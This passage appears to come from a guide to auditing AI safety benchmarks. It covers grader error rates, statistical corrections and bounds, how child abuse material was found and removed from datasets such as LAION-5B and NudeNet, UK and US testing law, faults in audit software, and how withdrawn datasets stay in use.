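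| Grader | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged | Reported failure rate if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailJudge (several Llama-3-70B agents) | 79% | 5% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 90% | 7% | 9% |
| CourtGuard (GPT-OSS-20B, one round of debate) | 96% | 11% | 13% |
| WildGuard | 94% | 15% | 17% |

As in surveys of rare behaviour, false alarms would outnumber real cases, and all four graders would give rates at least three times the true rate. The grader that catches the largest number of harmful answers does not give the most accurate rate.

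These error rates depend on the answers being graded. Most of the 850 answers were responses to attacks, but one of the nine sets consisted of 100 harmless answers to general instructions, and none of the four graders flagged any of them. GPT-OSS-Safeguard had an advantage because its instructions followed the same policy the annotators used. Some of the graders' "errors" may be matters of opinion, since the annotators were unanimous on only 64% of the answers in the most difficult set. Newer models may be better graders, but the auditor still has to measure their errors on answers from the benchmark being audited.

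### Correcting the failure rate

Suppose a grader flags 6% of a model's answers. People check a sample and find that the grader catches 90% of the real failures and flags 4% of the harmless answers by mistake. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which corrected the survey figures earlier, gives

true rate = (6% − 4%) / (90% − 4%) = 2.3%

In 10,000 answers, the grader would flag 600: 209 of the 233 or so real failures, and 391 harmless answers.

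If the auditor's 4% false-alarm rate came from 20 false alarms among 500 harmless answers, the real rate could be anywhere from about 2.5% to 6%, and the corrected failure rate could be anywhere from 4% to zero. Someone who wants to report 2.3% with any confidence needs to check several thousand harmless answers.

The auditor also has to measure the grader's errors separately for each model. Suppose two models both fail 2% of the time, but the second often describes at length the lie it refuses to tell. If the grader wrongly flags 4% of the first model's harmless answers and 8% of the second's, the measured failure rates will be 5.7% and 9.6%. The comparison would be unfair even if both models had the same items and the same grader.

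When failures are rare, it is often better to use the grader as a filter and have people read everything it flags. In the example, they would read 600 answers and confirm 209 failures, so the false-alarm rate would no longer matter. The remaining uncertainty, about how many failures the grader missed, is much smaller. If the grader catches 90% of failures, the true rate is 2.3%, and if it catches 80%, the rate is 2.6%.

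Random checking finds few of the failures a grader misses. Only about 23 of the 9,400 unflagged answers would be real failures, so a sample of 500 would typically contain one or two at most. The auditor can instead give the grader answers that people have already judged harmful and count how many it flags. Those answers should come from the model under test or one that writes like it, because a grader that flags one model's blunt lies may miss another's tactful ones.

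## Auditing material that cannot be shown or lawfully held

Relabelling items and rechecking grades both require people who are allowed to read the items. Outsiders often aren't, because the material identifies someone, would help a reader do harm, is illegal to possess, or would be useless as a test if it leaked. An auditor can still establish a lot, though readers of the audit have to take more on trust.

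### What Kinsey's promise of secrecy covered

Kinsey's interviewees needed the secrecy he promised them. A man who admitted to a homosexual affair in the 1940s could lose his job or go to prison. Kinsey made the same promise to King, which protected King but also helped hide that Kinsey's account of his sources was false. A reader who doubted that the figures came from nine men had no way to contact the sources and check.

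Kinsey could have kept King's name secret and still disclosed that four tables had a single source. Benchmark creators can similarly replace the names in the source table with code letters, lock away the text of the items and publish everything else. Readers then learn, for example, that contributor A wrote 320 of the 500 items without learning who A is.

An audit agreement should list the questions the auditor will answer as well as the files the auditor may open, because an auditor with access may still not check the data in question. The three statisticians who went to Bloomington concentrated on the interviews with adults. If someone had asked them to compare King's notebooks with the tables, they could have reported the result in a sentence without naming him.

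### Letting a few people look

In the simplest arrangement, a trusted outsider reads everything and publishes only the conclusions. If the company behind the petty-deceit benchmark hired an auditor but kept the right to approve the report, a favourable report would prove little, because the company could have suppressed an unfavourable one. The contract should require the auditor to publish the answer to every agreed question, whether or not it is favourable.

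Some material has very few possible auditors. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* describes the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, as one of a few organisations in the world licensed to actively search for child abuse content. Hardly anyone else can lawfully repeat its work, so a mistake could go unnoticed for a long time.

In a secure room, several people can check the same items on an offline computer and leave with notes but no copies. This is better than relying on one auditor, because a sceptic can repeat the work. The Kinsey Institute similarly lets researchers recount its coded answer sheets.

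The creators decide what to put in the secure room, so they could remove embarrassing items before anyone visits. To rule this out, they can publish a hash of the benchmark along with its score. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one letter. Visitors can recalculate it to confirm that the file in the room is the one the creators had when they published the score. The hash doesn't show that the items were genuine in the first place. Files that are illegal to possess are still illegal to keep in a secure room.

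### Counts and stand-ins

If outsiders can't inspect a dataset, its creators can at least publish counts. Readers can then check whether the counts are consistent, which sometimes reveals more than the headline figure. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* announced that reports of AI-generated abuse material had risen from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025. Items in the most serious category rose from 2,621 to 3,086, and from 41% to 56% of all illegal AI material. These figures imply that the total number of illegal items fell from about 6,400 to about 5,500, even though reports more than doubled.

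Dividing 2,621 by 0.41 gives about 6,400 items in 2024, and dividing 3,086 by 0.56 gives about 5,500 in 2025. So the number of reports more than doubled while the number of items apparently fell, which is possible because one report may cover many images. Quoting only the reports would give a different impression from quoting only the items. Neither figure shows whether the charity's staff classified the images correctly.

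Auditors can also use lawful substitutes for the original material. If a benchmark contains real blackmail letters, for example, its creators could rewrite them with invented people and secrets. A model that helps with the rewritten letters would probably help with the originals, but the rewriting may remove the odd phrasing that made some of the real letters hard to recognise as blackmail.

Stand-ins are best for testing equipment. An auditor who wants to know whether a search for illegal files works can hide 50 pictures of a teapot in the dataset, along with resized copies, and have the software look for them. If it finds all 50 originals but misses most of the resized copies, it may also miss illegal files that have been resized. The test doesn't measure how many illegal files the dataset holds.

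### Matching against known files

Police forces and child-protection organisations keep lists of fingerprints calculated from images they have judged illegal. An auditor can calculate the fingerprint of every file in a dataset and compare it with such a list without anyone looking at an image. The UK government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes how border officers use a police database of millions of files this way. Scanning a phone takes about 15 seconds, and the officer gets an alert but doesn't see the image.

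Some lists contain ordinary hashes, which miss a copy if anyone has changed a single pixel. Others contain perceptual fingerprints, which stay similar when someone resizes or slightly alters an image. These fingerprints, of which Microsoft's PhotoDNA is the best-known system, therefore find more copies, but they can occasionally match an innocent picture.

A confirmed match is strong evidence that a dataset contains illegal material. Finding no matches is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because no list includes images that nobody has reported yet, which covers most newly generated AI images. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that the British regulator Ofcom has tried to address this gap in its rules of November 2026, which will require large platforms to look for unlisted abuse material too, in content that users share publicly. The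 rules take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted outside auditor | Answers to the agreed questions from someone who has read the items | Whether the auditor was competent and free to report |
| Secure room | Whether a second reader reaches the same conclusion | Whether the creators removed anything first |
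| Published counts | Whether the figures agree with each other | Whether the judgements behind them are right |
| Lawful stand-ins | Whether the software and procedures work | How they perform on the real material |
| Matching against lists | Whether known illegal files are present | Whether unknown ones are |

### LAION-5B

The best-documented search of this kind examined LAION-5B, a dataset of more than 5.8 billion links to images on the public web, with their captions. The non-profit organisation LAION published it, and developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. As LAION pointed out, the dataset contains no images, so people who want to train a model on it download them from the links.

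In 2023 someone told the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, that the dataset seemed to contain abuse images and that nobody would act. The links in the tip produced no matches, but the team kept looking. Hendrix (2023) interviewed David Thiel, who led the investigation, in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*.

The team started with entries that LAION's own software had rated as probably pornographic and submitted those links to PhotoDNA. Checking all 5.8 billion links would have taken about 37 years at the default limit Thiel recalled, five queries a second. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that may lawfully view such images, examined the matches and discarded false ones. The team then looked for entries whose mathematical descriptions resembled those of the confirmed images, and found hundreds of thousands of new candidates to submit.

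Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, also used ordinary hashes and a classifier designed to spot abuse images not on any list. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.) According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers viewed no abuse content themselves.

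Thiel's team found 3,226 suspected images, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The true number was probably higher. About 30% of the links the team checked were already dead, and Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the total might be two to five times what he had found. Nobody can calculate the total from his results, because he searched where he expected to find the most.

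LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. It later complained that it had heard of the findings from a journalist only a day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is reasonable because an earlier warning would have let LAION remove the links sooner. But 404 Media found messages showing that LAION's leaders had known since 2021 that their datasets might contain such images. An auditor should agree at the start whom to inform and how quickly.

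Thiel worried that if LAION removed the illegal links from its dataset, a public record of the deleted links would serve as a directory of abuse images. LAION therefore also deleted about 65 million other entries, so that the illegal links would be hidden among them if anyone compared the two versions. A stricter version leaves out 176 million entries.

LAION (2024) released the cleaned dataset as Re-LAION-5B in August 2024. It had removed 2,236 links, including all 1,008 of the confirmed ones, without opening any of them. It found them using about 16.2 million hashes from the IWF and the Canadian Centre, and more from Thiel. This was possible because LAION already had hashes of the images in the dataset, calculated in 2023 to prevent tampering.

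LAION reports 1,129 matches with the Canadian list, 18 with the IWF's and 1,714 with Thiel's, and gives their total as 2,236. The three counts add up to 2,861, so presumably 625 of the matches were repeats.

It also calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on links to potential abuse images known to its partners, and concludes that talk of many thousands was wrong. The figure may well be an upper bound on working links to listed images, since many of the links were probably dead. But it can't rule out thousands of illegal images in the original dataset, because exact hashes miss altered copies and no list covers images that nobody has reported. LAION estimates that the 1,228 links Stanford had not confirmed were dead. Some surely were, but Stanford had checked only part of the dataset, so it may have missed others.

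### NudeNet

Researchers use NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images, to develop software that detects nudity. In *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* (2025), the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported nearly 680 images in the collection that the charity knew or suspected to be abuse material or other harmful images of minors. More than 120 of them showed victims who had already been identified or were otherwise known to the charity.

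The charity combined image matching with review by its own staff, who are permitted to view such images. It didn't search for abuse material it had not seen before, so this count is also incomplete. About one image in a thousand was a problem, compared with roughly one link in 2.6 million in LAION-5B, but the searches were too different for the comparison to mean much.

NudeNet was distributed as image files, so everyone who downloaded the whole collection got copies of the abuse images. It had been available on the website Academic Torrents since June 2019. The charity sent a removal notice and the images are no longer available there, but removing them there doesn't delete the copies on researchers' computers. The charity found more than 250 academic works that cited or used the dataset or a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined more closely, 13 had used the images and 29 had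 used the classifier.

Many of these researchers were presumably trying to make the internet safer and did not know what they were storing. A benchmark for moderation software could easily have the same problem, because its creators also look for sexual images. They should have a child-protection organisation check the files before anyone distributes them.

### The law in the UK

Tests can also produce illegal material. British law forbids making or possessing sexual images of children, including AI-generated ones, so someone who tests whether a model will produce one may commit a crime if it does. Possessing advice on how to abuse children is also an offence, and a saved chatbot answer could contain such advice. In its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the UK Home Office accepted that companies that try to test their models for this are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk".

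On 12 November 2025 the UK government proposed a defence for authorised testers. Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the defence would also cover tests for extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and advice on grooming. The government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* named AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. Ministers could attach conditions, charge fees and create fines for testers who broke the rules.

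The proposal became sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which came into force on 29 June 2026. They allow a minister to create the defence through regulations, which Parliament must approve, and to authorise individual testers. Section 111 therefore protects a company only once the regulations are in force and the company has an authorisation. Another section of the Act, in force since the same day, makes an organisation guilty of an offence that a senior manager commits while acting within their authority, so a senior manager who approves an unlawful test could make the company criminally liable.

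The power covers tests of whether technology can create prohibited material or was made to do so. A harmful-content benchmark may instead test whether a moderation model recognises such material, and someone auditing its labels would want to view stored images. On a plain reading, section 111 covers neither activity unless it is connected with a test of the first kind.

### The law in the United States

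US federal law also makes it a crime to knowingly possess sexual abuse images of children, including computer-generated images that look like photographs of a real child. The law has no general exception for research. It provides a narrow defence for people who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. In *United States v. Matthews* (2000), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a journalist who said he had exchanged images while researching a story. As of 2025, Congress had not created a defence for authorised testers like the one planned in Britain.

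The law is less clear about people who hold such images without knowing it. Thiel told Hendrix that legislators had been thinking of deliberate possession, and that nobody was sure what the rules meant for someone with a thousand illegal images among almost six billion. Once auditors suspect a particular file, they can no longer claim ignorance of it. They should take legal advice before searching and never copy a suspect file as evidence.

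Developers can look for some warning signs without generating anything illegal. Thiel said that early versions of Stable Diffusion could produce abuse images partly because their training data included both pictures of children and pictures of adult sexual activity, and such models are good at combining things. An auditor who finds both in a model's training data has good reason for concern. But that finding doesn't show whether the model's safeguards work, which the British defence is meant to let testers check.

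### Items that creators hold back

Most secret benchmark items are legal. MLCommons hides the official half of AILuminate mainly to prevent test leakage, while other creators hide items because a reader could misuse them. An item hidden to prevent leakage can be published once testers stop using it, but a prompt that would help someone make a weapon remains dangerous after testing ends.

So creators could mark each item as either "secret until retired" or "never public". The request for a note about mouldy cake would belong in the first group. Once those items were retired and published, readers could check the labels and recalculate old scores, and a hash published at the outset would prove that nobody had changed the items. The drawback is the delay, because if the hidden half turned out to be full of duplicates, people who had relied on its scores would not find out until years later.

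Reviewers can use the practice half to estimate the error rate in the official half. Suppose they check 200 practice prompts and find six (3%) in the wrong category. If MLCommons split the prompts at random, the official half should have about the same error rate. An outside auditor can test this by taking 100 prompts from each half and asking someone to sort them without knowing which half each came from. If the two halves look alike, a model that fails much less often on the practice prompts has probably trained on them.

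Secrecy also applies unequally, because the company under test receives the prompts and may see them before any independent critic does. A contract can forbid the company from keeping them, but outsiders can't easily check whether it has complied.

Thiel could examine LAION-5B only because LAION had published it, and he suspected that companies with secret training data had the same problem to varying degrees. But publication also gave the links to everyone who downloaded the dataset. For a benchmark of dangerous prompts, the best compromise is probably to let several independent reviewers inspect it in a secure room, though someone has to pay for the room and be willing to let critics in.

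### The auditors that six companies agreed to hire

Outside auditors may soon have more access in the United States. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The agreement carries out voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September, which the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026) discusses in *What's In A Name?*

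Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the companies are supposed to have hired their auditors. The reported terms don't specify whether the auditors may see test data. An auditor of internal controls could confirm that a company ran every required test and that a manager signed the results without reading any test items. That would catch a company that skipped its tests, but not one that used a chatbot to write test items it presented as real user requests.

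To find that out, the auditors would need permission to read the items, question the suppliers and publish what they found. A voluntary agreement can't permit them to view illegal images, so they would still depend on organisations such as the Canadian Centre for those.

### Using data gained through crime

Even when auditors may lawfully see the data, they have to decide whether anyone should use data that exists only because someone committed a crime. The best-known debate concerns data from the Dachau concentration camp, where Nazi doctors under Sigmund Rascher immersed prisoners in ice-cold water to study how the body loses heat. Many of the prisoners died in these experiments, which were meant to help the German air force save pilots who came down in the sea.

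Researchers kept citing the results for decades. In the 1980s some hypothermia specialists argued that the records could help them save people from drowning or freezing, and that no decent scientist could repeat the experiments. Others thought publishing the figures would make murder look like medical research.

In *Nazi Science* (1990), the surgeon Robert Berger examined the records and concluded that the data were unsound. The experiments had followed no orderly plan, and the reports left out basic facts about the victims, such as their age and nutrition. The results were inconsistent, and there were signs that Rascher had falsified some of them. Both sides of the ethical debate had mostly assumed that the data were sound, and Berger thought the debate would probably never have started if people had understood how poor the work was.

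It therefore makes sense to check whether data is reliable before arguing about whether it may be used. Kinsey's tables fail that check too, since King's figures can't help any child or doctor. Unreliable data may be common in such cases, because people who commit crimes in the name of research seldom let independent observers watch. But an honest record of a crime is possible, and it could contain something valuable.

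The case for using such a record is that refusing doesn't undo the crime, and using it might spare someone else from harm. Some victims might want that. Others might feel that researchers were profiting from their suffering, and the dead can't be asked. Use could also reward the people who committed the crime. That objection is weak for reading records from a camp that closed in 1945, but much stronger for abuse images, which are still traded. According to the UK government's factsheet, offenders trade new images for access to closed forums, so anyone who paid for such images or asked for more could be encouraging further abuse.

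The victims' interests also depend on the kind of record. Nobody can recognise a child from a figure in Kinsey's tables, though survivors could reasonably object to seeing their abuse described as a "response". An image shows a particular person, who may now be an adult and still fear that a colleague will see it. For that person, another copy on a university's server is a further violation, even if the researcher means well. The Stanford report also warned that repeated copies in training data reinforce the images of specific victims.

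A rule against all use of such material would harm victims too. The fingerprint lists that LAION and the Canadian Centre used come from records of abuse, and without them nobody could find and remove those images in large numbers. These lists are much easier to defend than the image collections, because they help remove the pictures from circulation and very few people have to see the pictures. A benchmark creator who wants to test with real abuse material should have to show that neither a fingerprint nor a lawful substitute would work, and should consult an organisation that works with survivors before deciding.

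## Deciding what to keep, correct or withdraw

After checking the items, labels and grader, an auditor has to decide what to do about the faults. Suppose the petty-deceit benchmark has grown to 600 items and a company has tested two models on it. Half the items come from an online forum, and whoever collected them kept no record of the threads, dates or accounts. The other half have good records.

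| Source | Items | A's failures | B's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum, no records | 300 | 60 (20%) | 30 (10%) |
| Paid testers | 150 | 9 (6%) | 18 (12%) |
| Experts | 100 | 5 (5%) | 9 (9%) |
| Generated by a model | 50 | 2 (4%) | 4 (8%) |
| All | 600 | 76 (12.7%) | 61 (10.2%) |

A looks worse than B on the whole benchmark, but about twice as safe on the 300 items with records, where A fails 5.3% and B fails 10.3%.

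### Leaving out one source at a time

Leave-one-source-out analysis recalculates the result without each source in turn.

| Source left out | A | B | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | 5.3% | 10.3% | B |
| Paid testers | 14.9% | 9.6% | A |
| Experts | 14.2% | 10.4% | A |
| Generated by a model | 13.5% | 10.4% | A |

Only the forum items change the ranking. (Gebhard and Johnson did much the same when they removed the prisoners from Kinsey's data, but their results hardly moved.)

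The ranking also depends on the share of forum items. A looks worse than B whenever they make up more than a third of the benchmark, and they probably make up half only because forum posts are easy to collect. Weighting the four sources equally would give A 8.75% and B 9.75%, which reverses the order. Yang and colleagues did a similar check in their audit of agent leaderboards. When they gave each software project equal weight, GPT-4.1's ten-point gap barely changed, to 10.9 points.

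The forum items may still be valid. If they are real requests full of slang that A handles poorly, removing them would hide a real weakness. The auditor should read the 60 items that A failed. The auditor might find that 24 of them are copies of one request for a fake dentist's note, which B refuses every time. Counting that request once would lower A's failure rate to 9.2% and raise B's to 10.6%, so the duplicates would explain the ranking and the auditor could keep the rest of the forum items.

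Like the error bars, the method does not detect faults that sources share. For example, it would miss the problem if the paid testers had secretly copied from the same forum.

B's higher failure rate on the other 300 items is not certain either. The five-point gap has a margin of error of about 4.3 points if those items are independent. If they provide only as much information as 150 independent items, the margin is about 6.1 points and the models may be equally safe.

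### Worst-case bounds

A cautious auditor might refuse to assume anything about the doubtful half. If the company replaced the 300 forum items with sound ones, A might fail none of them or all of them. Together with its 16 failures on the other items, that makes between 16 and 316 failures in 600, so A's failure rate lies between 2.7% and 52.7%. For B, the limits are 5.2% and 55.2%. These are worst-case bounds, and the general formula is

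lower bound = failure rate on the sound items × share of sound items

upper bound = lower bound + share of doubtful items

The gap between the bounds always equals the doubtful share of the data, which here is 50 percentage points. Collecting another 10,000 posts from the same forum would widen the gap.

*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) applies the same reasoning to election polls. Interviewers for a New York Times/Siena College poll in the summer of 2024 called more than 113,000 voters and got answers from 1,532. The pollsters reported a margin of sampling error of 2.8 points. With no assumption about the people who didn't answer, the margin for a candidate's share would be about 49 points. Few people think the poll was that inaccurate, but the calculation shows how much its apparent precision depends on the people who answered being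 like those who didn't.

In 1954, the three statisticians who reviewed Kinsey's work used these bounds to show how much people who refused interviews could have changed the results. Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, regret that later researchers didn't take up the idea. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives a likely reason: Cochran, one of the three, abandoned such bounds for surveys because they were often very wide.

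Even wide bounds can reveal a hidden assumption. Horowitz and Manski studied a survey of 6,812 young Americans. In 1991, 4,332 were known to have a job and 1,256 gave no information, so the share with a job was between 64% and 82%. The survey's standard weights gave 79.6%, which is within that range but would be correct only if 87% of the missing people had jobs, compared with 78% of those who answered. Other research had found that people who dropped out of the survey had been less likely to have jobs before they left.

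The auditor can do something similar with the two models. A is worse overall only if its failure rate on the doubtful half is more than five points higher than B's. The measured difference is ten points, so the auditor needs to judge whether faults in the forum items could account for more than half of it, which is much easier to discuss than a range from 2.7% to 52.7%.

It also helps to know the largest share of the data that could be wrong. Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, work out what researchers can conclude in that case. Suppose the auditor establishes that at most 60 forum items, a tenth of the benchmark, are unsound. If the company replaced them with sound items, A's failure rate would be between 2.7% and 22.7%. If it deleted them instead, the rate on the remaining 540 would be between 3.0% and 14.1%. The second range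 is narrower because it doesn't depend on how A would do on replacements.

Researchers can also make a limited assumption about the missing answers and test how much it changes the estimate. Of 6,136 Edinburgh students asked in a 1993 survey whether they had ever had sexual intercourse, 37.6% declined to answer. Of those who did answer, 73% said yes, so the worst-case bounds are 46% and 83%. *Sensitivity analysis for incomplete data via unmeasured confounding* (2023) instead assumes that some unmeasured trait affects both students' behaviour and their willingness to answer. Across the range of effect strengths it tries, the estimate is off by at most about 3% of its value, or roughly two percentage points. This is reassuring only if the real trait's effects are no stronger than those tried.

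### Choosing what to do with the doubtful half

The company that built A would like the forum items removed, and B's builders would like them kept. Whoever decides should therefore write down the rule for excluding items before seeing either model's score. Yang and colleagues chose and filtered their comparison tasks without looking at any model's answers. If everyone at the company has already seen the scores, it can ask an outsider who hasn't seen them to write the rule.

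Keeping the forum items is reasonable if the claim doesn't depend on their origin, for example, if the company only wants to show that A can fail. Keeping them would also be reasonable if the auditor found the original posts for a random sample of them.

Relabelling is a good way to fix wrong labels. It takes little work because the items stay the same and the company only has to score the answers again, but it doesn't help with missing records.

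Reporting results by source keeps all the data and lets readers see that A does worse on the forum items and better on the others. But many readers will still quote a single number, and the rates for small sources are imprecise. For example, two failures in 50 items are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%.

The company can also narrow its claim from "how often A helps people deceive each other" to "how often A fails on 300 documented items". The narrower claim is accurate and easy to make, though less useful to a buyer. It also has to appear in the headline, because few readers will look for it in an appendix.

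Replacing the forum items is the best long-term solution if real requests matter to the claim, but it is slow and expensive, and it makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. For at least one release, the company should run the same models on both versions so that readers can tell whether scores changed because of the model or the test.

Withdrawal makes sense when the material is illegal, harms the people in it or can't be repaired. Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures for training software to recognise objects, had categories named after racist and misogynistic slurs. Its creators withdrew it, explaining that there were too many pictures, each only 32 pixels wide, to check reliably by eye (*Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research*, 2020). *Multimodal datasets* (2021) argues that closing a dataset after an audit is often a step backwards because it does little about the underlying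 problems. That argument doesn't apply to abuse images, which nobody should keep for study, but it is a good reason not to delete 300 forum posts that anyone can read in an afternoon.

Removing a source can also remove the only items on a rare but serious subject. Suppose the forum half contains the benchmark's only twelve items about deceiving elderly relatives over money, and A fails six of them. The 50% failure rate is very imprecise, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 79%. But the six failures are real, and deleting the items would lower A's failure rate while removing the company's only evidence of the problem. The company should keep such items on a separate list that doesn't count towards the score, fix the failures, and have experts write a properly documented set on the subject.

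For the whole benchmark, I would combine several of these remedies: base the headline on the 300 documented items, publish the forum results separately, and start collecting replacements. The company could report this on half a page:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What does the score measure? | How often A and B fail on 300 items with known origins |
| What is the result? | A 5.3% (16 failures), B 10.3% (31 failures); the gap is 5 points, with a margin of at least 4.3 |
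| What is left out, and why? | 300 forum items without records (A 20%, B 10%) |
| Does leaving it out matter? | Yes, it reverses the ranking; leaving out any other source does not |
| What if nothing is assumed about the missing half? | A 2.7% to 52.7%, B 5.2% to 55.2% |
| What does the result not support? | Any claim about which model is safer in real use |
| What happens next? | Experts write items on deceiving elderly relatives; the company collects 300 documented requests |

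### How audits go wrong

An audit is also a measurement, and its software can be faulty. When Li and colleagues edited benchmark items to see whether scores changed as they should, they found five kinds of fault in their own work. One was that edits never reached the scoring program.

Another fault was in the software that extracted a model's answer from its free text. On one benchmark, it could find an answer in only 44% of a model's responses and counted the other 56% as wrong. An edit that changed only the model's phrasing could therefore change its score.

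The scoring could also depart from the benchmark's own method. CrowS-Pairs compares the probabilities a model assigns to a stereotyped sentence and a less stereotyped version of it. The auditors' software counted the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer, so a model that nearly always assigned it the higher probability scored 0.99, which looked like near-perfect fairness.

The fourth fault was in the error bars. An early version of the software drew random samples of the original and edited items separately, although each edited item was paired with its original. This made the error bars on the difference between the two sets unreliable.

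The fifth was a matter of interpretation. On BBQ, a test of social bias, one model's answers didn't change when the auditors swapped the social groups in the questions. A fair model should behave like that, but so would a model that was only guessing, and this one scored barely better than chance.

One fault appeared only during repairs. The auditors had rewritten the scoring for ToxiGen, a test of whether models recognise toxic text, to compare the probabilities of two particular words. But the program checked only the 50 most likely words, which usually included neither of the two. It then gave a default answer, so some of the edits seemed to have no effect at all. Li and colleagues noticed the fault only when they inspected the raw probabilities.

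Their study covers two small models and five benchmarks, with 200 items from each benchmark. None of the ten pairs of model and benchmark could have passed all six checks, because two of the checks were still proposals. They say their list of faults is incomplete, they haven't tested whether it applies to other audits, and they draw no conclusion about the five benchmarks. The study shows that such faults occur, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

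Other auditors have found faults in their own tools. Yang and colleagues also tested whether models could reproduce the code of known bug fixes, and had people check the program that scored the answers. They couldn't establish that the program recognised enough real reproductions, and both times it reported that DeepSeek-V4-Flash had reproduced a fix, it was wrong. They therefore rightly left the question open instead of publishing a number they couldn't defend.

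For the 600-item benchmark, a second person should recalculate the table from the raw answers. They should also open a few dozen items from each source, because a sorting error in the spreadsheet could have labelled the experts' items "forum".

### How withdrawn data stay in use

DukeMTMC is a set of videos from eight cameras on Duke University's campus. The people in them had not consented, according to *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020). Its creators took it down in 2019, after critical reporting. In *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan found at least 135 later papers that used the data. *The importance of tracking dataset retractions and updates* (2020) notes that 116 of these used datasets that other researchers had derived from the original.

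In a later, fuller study, *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) read about a fifth of the papers that cited DukeMTMC or its derivatives and found 73 uses in papers from 2020 alone. If that fifth was typical, the total for the year was around 365. They could no longer find the original files anywhere, but two derived datasets still contained the images.

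Some of these researchers may not have known about the withdrawal. The dataset's web page stopped working. One of its creators apologised in June 2019, but not through an official channel, and nobody published a notice to stop using the data.

Scientific papers have the same problem even though journals publish formal retractions. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after the year of its retraction. Only 722 (5.4%) mentioned the retraction. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) found that 53% of a random sample of 397 retracted papers from all fields had at least one citation a year or more after retraction. But most had very few of these late citations, and one paper received 637 of the 2,210.

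Retraction has some effect. Hsiao and Schneider describe an earlier study that compared citations of 250 papers over equal periods before and after retraction, and citations fell for 240 of them. Publicity probably helps too. *The Lancet* partly retracted Andrew Wakefield's paper linking a vaccine to autism in 2004 and fully retracted it in 2010. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* reports that 38% of the works citing it between 2005 and 2010 mentioned the partial retraction. Between 2011 and 2018, 72% mentioned either the partial or the full retraction.

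Withdrawn material also stays in language models' training data. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training models, contains about 12,200 retracted ones. For 79% of them, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. A withdrawn benchmark could remain in training data too, so its items would be a poor choice for a new test.

Clear labels might help. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected wording of 59 passages of European law and asked which one applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected wording 53% of the time, little better than chance. When each version had a date and the newer one was marked as a correction, the four larger models were right at least 99% of the time. But the labels were in the question, and Gracia didn't test whether they would work in training data. Gracia also reports that one AI model did nearly all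 the reading and judging for the study, and that six of the study's quality controls failed.

### What a public correction should contain

*Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* lists reasons why researchers keep citing retracted work, including unclear marking, notices that are hard to find and missing explanations. A correction can avoid all three and still be short. For the petty-deceit benchmark, it might read:

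> Correction, 8 March 2027. Version 1.0 of this benchmark included 300 forum items described as real requests. We have no record of where they came from. An outside auditor discovered this on 12 January while tracing a sample. Removing these items changes model A's failure rate from 12.7% to 5.3% and model B's from 10.2% to 10.3%. We withdraw our statement that B is safer than A, and we don't yet know which is safer in real use. Version 1.1 omits the forum items. We ask users to stop using version 1.0, or any dataset derived from it, to compare models. We list the code numbers of the removed items and the hashes of both versions below.

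Auditors have to include the old figures so that someone who has quoted 12.7% can recognise the mistake. Li and colleagues recommend that auditors also record how they found each fault, which results it affected, whether a repair introduced it, and what remains unfixed. If the fault was in the software, auditors should add a test that would catch it again.

The notice should appear at the benchmark's original address, where existing links lead, and stay there after the files are removed. The download should include the same warning in machine-readable form. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) recommends updating a dataset's documentation with each new version, so version 1.1 needs a new datasheet. If the removed items are dangerous or illegal, the company should give the list of them only to people who need it to clean their copies. A public list could help others find the material, as Thiel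 feared with LAION-5B.

Finally, the company should write to everyone it knows to have used the benchmark, starting with those who have built other datasets from it. Searching for papers that cite the benchmark will find many of these users but probably not all. Peng and colleagues kept finding derived datasets missing from their list, and they knew of no systematic way to find the rest.
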